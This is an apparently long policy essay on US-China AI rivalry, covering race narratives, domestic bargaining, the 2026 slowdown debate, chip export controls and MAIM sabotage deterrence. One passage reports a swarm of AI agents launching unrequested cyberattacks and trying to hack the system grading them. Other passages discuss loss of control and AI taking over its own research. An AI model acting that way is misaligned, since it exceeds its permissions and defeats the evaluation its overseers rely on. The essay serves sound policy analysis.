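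Trump has told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and the White House says Beijing has agreed to use the label too. An American promise to win at "super intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with artificial superintelligence (ASI).

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan a few days after the American plan. In it, Beijing proposes to govern AI through the United Nations, help developing countries adopt and regulate it, and build an international framework for AI safety. Hine thinks this reflects both conviction and diplomatic strategy. Xi similarly said at the White House that AI should stay "always under human control". He may well have meant it, but a country in second place also has a selfish reason to favour rules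 that would slow the country ahead of it.

China's domestic AI policy is mostly about putting AI to use. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, published by Brookings as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan described national programmes such as "AI Plus", which aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. He added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack.

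Some evidence suggests that China has larger ambitions. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that the head of the technology company Alibaba has said AGI is now its primary objective, and Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. A company's goal doesn't show what its government wants, and companies like to impress investors. Still, a country whose companies pursue AGI may end up in a race that its government never announced. That applies at least as much to the United States, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that his company is beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence.

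### How large is the American lead?

Chan estimated in April 2026 that China's best models were "several months or more" behind the American frontier. He found that American models led clearly in tests of mathematics, coding and long tasks that AI agents carry out alone, and he attributed China's lag partly to a shortage of computing power caused by American export controls and limited capital. By September, American reporters were describing Chinese start-ups as catching up faster, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). Guancha complains in the title that Americans drag China into every argument about whether to slow AI down. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

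Abiri uses a different measure, from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, by which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Both figures can be right, because two systems may score almost the same on an established test while one is well ahead at tasks the test doesn't cover, and the last few points may take months to gain.

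Neither figure is a good measure of national power. In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination, and why people treat that advantage as more decisive than manufacturing, energy, minerals or alliances. The two countries also depend on each other for AI. Hine puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, at 92%, while China processes about 90% of the world's rare earth minerals.

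### Is there a race to superintelligence?

Whether a few months' lead matters depends on what AI will be able to do. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines.

- **Dominance.** AI will soon do most AI research itself. The leader's AI then improves faster than the follower's, so even a small lead keeps growing until the leader can disarm everyone else at little cost.
- **Extinction.** Progress is just as fast, but nobody can control the result, so being first is worth nothing.
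- **Replacement.** AI takes over much of the work people do without overturning the balance of power. A country that is six months behind loses some business.

China's emphasis on applying AI across the economy makes most sense under the replacement doctrine. The dominance doctrine has had more influence in Washington. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes a widespread belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins.

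The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

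They also point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from the story of a race. In a 2025 submission on AI policy, for instance, OpenAI warned the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In earlier rivalries, groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. This is a reason to check the companies' claims, though they may still be right.

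The evidence that China is not racing to ASI is fairly weak. A government that was behind would have good reason to hide its plans, and it could pursue ASI in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers. Rendall and colleagues show that the claim that China is racing is unproven. This undermines people who treat the claim as fact, but it isn't enough to reassure a defence official who worries that it may be true.

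Leopold Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism". He holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that it must not botch the job. His argument doesn't depend on China already racing. In 2024 he predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would be a formidable adversary "if and when" it mobilised for AGI. On this view, America could lose its independence for good if it fails to prepare, which would be worse than wasting money and taking some extra risk to prepare for a race that never comes.

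Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would make AI safer. The leader could use part of it to work for extra months on alignment, which means making AI do what its developers intend. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules against the spread of dangerous AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, makes a related argument that contrasts two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because Washington tightened its controls on computing power. In the other, Washington did not tighten them, and China is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese models, so it has a commercial interest in the first scenario.

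Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would neither attack before the United States finished building ASI nor refuse its terms afterwards. They also doubt that the United States would give up some of its lead to work on safety, because the Trump administration has announced a goal of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether ASI would be aligned. The second objection seems stronger to the extent that it concerns what a government has done.

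### Could talk of a race start one?

If prudence requires Washington to assume the worst about Beijing, the same reasoning applies to Beijing, which has more evidence for its suspicions. Trump says openly that he wants to win. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A Chinese planner who reads this might recommend that China start its own crash programme. American intelligence might then discover the programme, and those who had warned of a race would believe they had been right. Rendall and colleagues fear that the United States could in this way provoke China into a race it has not yet joined.

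The danger depends on how much American behaviour affects Chinese behaviour. In the trust game from RAND's model with c = 3, if there is a 30% chance that China races when the United States is careful, being careful is worth 4.5 to the United States. Racing is worth almost as much, 4.4, if China's plans stay the same, but only 3.2 if it raises the chance of China racing to 90%. If China is 80% likely to race whatever the United States does, however, racing is worth 3.4 and being careful only 2, so Aschenbrenner's advice to race is sound.

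There is little evidence about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Rendall and colleagues say that China may react, but they don't identify a decision in Beijing that American talk has already caused. China also adopted its 2017 plan years before a race to ASI became a common theme in Washington. Still, the prudence argument is incomplete if it treats China's plans as fixed.

Race talk can also do harm even if China doesn't react to it, by changing what risks American officials will accept. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials who think the same way about AI could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind.

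### Leaders bargain at home too

So far "Washington" and "Beijing" have each stood for a single actor with one set of aims. The political scientist Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with the foreign government and also with the legislators, agencies, companies and voters at home whose support the deal needs. Putnam calls the deals that would get enough support at home a country's win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

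A hypothetical AI agreement sets how many months ahead of China the United States may stay. If domestic politics prevent the United States from accepting a lead shorter than six months and China from accepting one longer than four, no agreement is possible, even if both presidents want one. If American opinion shifts so that three months is enough, both countries could accept any lead between three and four months.

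A small win-set can be useful in bargaining. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything less than a four-month lead may get four months instead of three. But if the win-set is too small, no deal is possible. Putnam also distinguishes breaking a promise on purpose from involuntary defection, in which a leader cannot deliver on a promise because people at home refuse. A foreign government that expects either will be reluctant to sign.

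In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make informal promises without it, but the next president can drop them. Some members of Congress have cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI rules warned that the country would lose the race without it. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law.

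Government agencies matter because they have to judge whether a rival is keeping its commitments. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, set up to cut federal spending, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant dismissing most of those who worked on AI, including AI safety.

AI companies would have to carry out much of what a president promised, and they have a lot to lose. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and ties roughly 40% of the stock market to it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has praised "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But in July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare to "pace" automated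 AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). One of the employees, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

ABC News reports that public worry about catastrophic AI had been growing before the September summit, and local communities have objected to data centres. Such worries presumably widen the range of safety agreements that could win domestic approval in the United States, unless voters worry even more about China.

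Unlike an American president, Xi does not have to persuade a Senate. Hine writes that Chinese policy used to come from many competing authorities, a system known as "fragmented authoritarianism", but that policymaking has become more centralised. That should make it easier for Xi to keep a promise if he wants to. It also makes it harder for him to claim that domestic politics constrain him, and harder for Americans to find out who in the Chinese system objects to a deal.

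### The slowdown of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack into the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

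He said that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
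3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with checks on compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators do not slow development by themselves, and the limits on speed depended on other companies and governments, although reporters described the commitment as a slowdown. Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development that month, according to ABC News, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

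Guancha reports Amodei as saying that a global slowdown should, at least in the near term, preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. He reportedly argued that if America restrained itself heavily because it trusted China to do the same, and China did not, China could gain a geopolitical advantage. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of Chinese hands.

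In Putnam's terms, this condition should have made a slowdown easier to accept in the United States, but it did not persuade the hawks. Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had come out against a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that if Anthropic and OpenAI really thought their models were dangerous, they were free to slow down by themselves.

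The same condition made the plan much harder to accept in Beijing. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026). The editorial was not a negotiating position, and Xi was milder at the White House ten days later. Still, it is hard to see why any Chinese government would agree to a slowdown designed to keep it in second place without getting something substantial in return.

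American antitrust law also made a joint slowdown harder. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. In June, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause, Nicholas Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent one. Guancha reports that within days of Amodei's essay, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that AI needed some slowing down or oversight. Public statements like these are probably safe, because courts usually want evidence that rivals actually made an agreement, not just that they said similar things. But the risk of a lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the private talks that a real slowdown would need.

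The big AI companies have called for an antitrust exemption, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, consider the request a ruse. Trump opposed a slowdown and the companies were unsure whether they could lawfully arrange one, so nobody on the American side could promise Beijing a slower pace.

On 29 September, the companies' leaders signed a more modest, voluntary accord with Trump. It included independent audits and protections against AI unintentionally gaining access to systems. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

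In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress legislate speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### Does giving up regulation buy security?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks governments weaken their own security when they drop safety rules to get ahead. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. That belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

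On the first, he argues that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last, citing the narrowing gap in the AI Index. On the second, he draws mostly on research about environmental rules, which has found generally small effects on competitiveness and some cases in which regulation encouraged innovation. On the third, he argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to engineered pathogens later, and in the long run to AGI that nobody can control. If each country deregulates because it fears the other, both end up less safe, which is what his title refers to.

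His first argument has a weakness. A rival can match every American model within months and still never catch up, because by then the Americans have a new one. Chan found a gap of "several months or more" in April 2026, over a year after the AI Index had put the difference at two percent. If the dominance doctrine is right, a lead of a few months when AI takes over AI research could be the only lead that matters.

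The think tank IFP offers the best available reply to Abiri, although it does not address him. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Noahpinion's summary of IFP's report, recommends extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations. It also recommends transparency, research on verification, and using the dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. This is a good argument for having a lead but not for deregulation, since IFP also wants new rules.

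Abiri's second argument works better for some rules than for others. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous virus, and this hardly slows AI development. Screening also protects Americans whatever China does, and the quick spread of AI makes it more valuable, because many people will soon have the capabilities of today's frontier models. The speed limits that Amodei wants, however, are meant to slow development, so findings about car factories and pollution are little help in judging them. An American government that worries about relative gains could adopt the screening rule now, but it would probably want China to accept a speed limit too.

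## What does denying a rival chips and models gain, and what does it cost?

A country can use its lead in AI to work on safety only while it is ahead. The United States protects its lead mostly by denying China technology, mainly chips. A Chinese lab can hire good researchers and read published algorithms, but it cannot easily replace American-designed hardware.

### How chip controls work

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory to get data quickly, and nearly all of it comes from two South Korean companies and one American one. Each of these steps is a choke point, because a government that controls it can hold up every step that follows.

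Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls can apply to chips made abroad with American technology or software. TSMC therefore needs American permission to make some chips for Chinese customers.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. It reviews applications case by case or with a presumption of denial, which usually means refusal. One of its main measures is total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

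Chinese developers have three main ways around the controls. The simplest is smuggling, in which intermediaries buy chips and ship them to China through other countries. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives unofficial prices from mainland China. At the end of October 2026, sellers were asking over 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American controls keep out of China, cost over 20 million yuan. Prices that high mean smugglers are not meeting demand.

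Renting chips abroad is easier. A data centre in Malaysia buys them legally, and a Chinese company uses them over the internet, so the hardware never enters China. The New York Times found that a firm called Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

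Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves much of the money and computing power that the stronger model's developer spent finding out what worked. Chip controls cannot stop distillation, because only text crosses the border. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have to check who their customers are and block accounts whose questions follow suspicious patterns.

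### From October 2022 to November 2026

BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections between chips, which kept them just within the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has far less computing power but plenty of memory, so it runs trained models well. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.

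The Biden administration's last big step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule also added what BIS called a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

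The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. It reversed course in July, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied to a deal over Chinese magnets. Nvidia then agreed to give the American government 15% of its revenue from the sales. But Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, whose total processing performance is nearly seven times the H20's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a rule in January and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Sales to China must not delay American orders, and China may receive at most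 half as many of a given chip as American customers do.

The last condition puts a concern about relative gains into law. If American customers buy a million H200s, Chinese customers can buy at most 500,000. BIS said the conditions were meant partly to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

American officials then seem to have been keen to approve sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

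By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Reuters' sources said that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland. Later that month Nvidia stopped shipping them.

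Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the previous quarter at $2.4 billion, about 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. That seems too little to account for the stockpile in Hong Kong, since $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 chips at $20,000 each, and H200s generally cost more than that. Either the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources think or many of the chips arrived some other way.

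The US next restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters anywhere in the world need a licence if they know that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) presented this as closing a loophole in the limits on physical shipments. Law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s.

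Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several linked sites. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has bought the chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need licences for advanced chips, because BIS worries that the chips will be diverted. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

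### How far has denial held China back?

Estimates of China's computing power depend on whether one counts what Chinese companies own or what they can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. The five largest American cloud companies owned 71%, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

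ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented and smuggled chips. It estimates that China can use computing power equal to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the world total, which was about 20 million. The two estimates cover somewhat different sets of chips, but much of the gap comes from renting, so the new rule could hurt China. The H200s in Hong Kong would increase ChinaTalk's figure by about a fifth.

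Chinese labs say they expect the loss of chips and models to slow them down. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to Reuters for the story in The Business Times. Z.AI had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation. One source thought the new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap with American models could be up to nine months.

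These are forecasts, mostly from anonymous people, made within days of the rule taking effect. Chinese labs also have an interest in talking about shortages while they ask Beijing to let the H200s in. And shortages encourage labs to get more out of the computing power they have. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. Still, the rental market was already changing. Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of one of Nvidia's top chips, the B300, had fallen by 7% since the end of October.

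Chinese chipmakers look stronger when measured by the number of chips they deliver than by computing power. They delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips China bought in 2025, including 812,000 from Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Nvidia's share was 55%, down from the 95% it claimed before export controls. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and they are less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit the main ways it could expand.

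Using satellite images, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. China has plenty of electricity to run data centres like this, but it lacks good chips and fast links between them. Huawei's latest networking system has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

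Denial has probably slowed China a good deal, though no one can observe how China would have done without it. Since 2025, Beijing has caused some of the slowdown itself. Chinese companies still seem to want American chips despite the unsold H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

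### Does a longer lead make anyone safer?

The safety argument for denial is that it lets American developers pause or slow down for longer. If they are eight months ahead and Washington never wants the lead to fall below three, they could stop for five months to study a worrying model, or work at half speed for ten. If denial stretches the lead to twelve months, they could stop for nine. Slowing China down helps even if the lead stays the same, because Chinese labs progressing at half their usual speed would need ten months to cover ground that would otherwise have taken five.

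Denial can also give the leading state something to bargain with. It also limits how many organisations can build frontier models, so a careless developer is less likely to build one it can't control.

All of this depends on the leader using the time for safety. Trump opposed a slowdown in September, and BIS justified the January rule by the need to maintain American "technological superiority". A government that values the lead for its own sake will want to extend it. Even a president who wanted to use the lead for safety would face competition at home, because a company that is a year ahead of its Chinese rivals may be only weeks ahead of an American one. Dario Amodei's plan tried to address this by combining chip controls with agreed limits on speed. Washington has so far tightened the controls but has not adopted the limits.

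A longer lead may also make a negotiated pause harder to reach. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to join a pause and the laggard less willing. Denying China chips and models therefore suits a plan for the United States to slow down on its own while staying ahead better than a plan for both countries to stop together, unless the United States offers China compensation.

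### What denial costs

Denying a rival chips and models is a textbook cause of the security dilemma. The same chips can help discover drugs, run a chatbot, break into computer networks and train a superintelligence, so a control meant to stop any one of these holds back the others too. Even if an American official wants only to keep China from using AI in weapons, a Chinese official will see a rival trying to slow the whole Chinese economy, and will prepare for worse.

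One sign of such preparation is China's effort to make its own chips. Critics of denial say that it speeds up this effort by shielding Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition. Nvidia's falling share fits their argument, and some analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set targets for one in its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025.

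When Washington offered to sell China H200 chips, Beijing rationed them, which AsiaOne attributes to concern about depending on American technology. This is some evidence that denial isn't the only reason China seeks self-sufficiency, and it weakens the argument that selling chips would keep China dependent on them. But earlier denial may still have contributed, since a government that has lost its supply once has good reason not to rely on it again. Critics could be right that the 2022 controls sped up Chinese chipmaking but wrong that lifting them would slow it down.

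This also affects how much leverage denial provides. An offer of H200s is worth little to a government that leaves 600,000 of them in warehouses. Access to Blackwell chips, overseas data centres or chipmaking equipment is probably worth more, because Chinese companies pay high prices for Blackwell chips, have relied on data centres abroad and cannot yet replace the equipment. As Chinese chips improve, the leverage from finished chips will shrink, while the leverage from equipment should last longer. Washington has also reduced its leverage by changing policy so often. It restricted the H20 in April and released it in July, which makes any offer it makes to supply chips for ten years worth less.

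China can retaliate too, because it has choke points of its own. In December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its controls on memory and chipmaking tools, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford briefly closed a factory in Chicago.

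China went further that October, a few days after Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Under the new Chinese rules, foreign companies would need China's permission to export products containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. The rules closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which had shown how a country can control goods made outside its borders. Trump and Xi met later that month, and each side suspended its latest measures for a year. The broader trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

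China retaliated over tariffs and blacklists as well as chips, so denial doesn't account for all of the retaliation. But the retaliation does limit how far the United States can take denial. The H20 chip came back on sale as part of a deal over magnets, so the United States had already used some of its leverage over chips to get rare earths rather than safety commitments.

Finally, denial reduces trust. Amodei's support for chip controls made it easy for the Global Times to dismiss his call for a slowdown. However, denial hasn't stopped the two governments from talking. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect, and Ng reports that their earlier meetings that year had produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the relationship. Better communication requires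 China to give up little, though. Beijing would have much more reason to suspect a trick if the United States asked it to stop training larger models while denying it chips.

### Which controls reduce risk as well?

Guarding models against theft and distillation has the best claim to serve both purposes, because it protects the American lead and keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists, who threaten both countries. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with things like bioweapons, but someone who distils a model can copy its skills without its refusals. Several Chinese labs also publish their weights, so abilities they gain by distillation can spread worldwide. Beijing will dislike losing a cheap way to catch up, but it has its own reasons to keep such abilities from criminals and terrorists. By this standard, repealing the export control on weights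 without replacing it was a mistake, although companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their weights anyway.

Checks on who rents computing power could both limit a rival's access and reduce shared risks, but the November rule mostly doesn't use them that way, because it sorts customers by where they are headquartered. A Chinese hospital group renting 800 H200s can trigger the licence requirement, while a reckless start-up in London renting 8,000 does not. Under a rule against misuse and loss of control, every large customer would have to say what it was training and how it would keep it secure. China could adopt the same rule for its own data centres, which it can hardly do with a rule aimed at Chinese companies.

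Controls on chipmaking equipment are harder to classify because they serve both safety and American advantage. They limit the number of places that can produce frontier hardware, and a future agreement would be easier to check if it covered fewer factories. They also do the most to preserve the American lead over the long run. But the same equipment makes chips for phones and cars as well as for AI, and Beijing is unlikely to believe that Washington withholds it for safety.

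Limits on the total number of chips that China may buy mainly help the United States compete with China, and sales can undermine even that aim. The 50% cap on H200s limits how many reach China but has little effect on how Chinese companies use them. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running models. An American government worried about superintelligence would prefer the reverse, because Chinese labs trying to reach the frontier need Nvidia's chips most for training.

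## Can threats of sabotage stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead?

Chip controls can slow a rival down but can't make it stop. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead anyway could attack the rival's AI project, or threaten to. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will do this, and argue that such threats could keep the peace if governments handle them well. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

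### How MAIM would work

The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Suppose the United States rushes to build ASI. If it loses control of the ASI, everyone is in danger, including China. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate China. China therefore has a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and American leaders who expect sabotage have less reason to start. The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed.

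The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, to overt cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and then to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the other side a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether those measures are enough.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state acts before a rival's AI project succeeds, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack as it would under mutual assured destruction (MAD). In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, since the project still fails. They see it as a stopgap for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

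To make the standoff less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, accept inspections, and avoid hardening their data centres. They compare the last measure to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences and so kept both superpowers vulnerable. Neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation.

### Seeing the rival and drawing a line

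David Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing a red line. The state making the threat must be able to explain the line, see when the rival crosses it, and have both the means and the will to respond. The response must harm the rival more than crossing the line would benefit it, and the rival must care about that harm. Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest weakness.

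In nuclear deterrence, the red line is a launch, which is usually easy to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line for AI at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. Dario Amodei's proposed speed limits are aimed at much the same thing, so the idea has some appeal outside deterrence theory.

But labs approach this point gradually. If AI does 60% of a lab's research this month, 70% the next and 80% the month after, it is hard to say which month justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem", because a state can get what it wants through steps that are each too small to fight over. Abecassis adds that a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, so a line around AI research might cover most frontier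 development. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside the lab.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. However, everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas AIs could take over a lab's research without anyone outside noticing. China might therefore be unsure both where the line was and whether the United States had crossed it.

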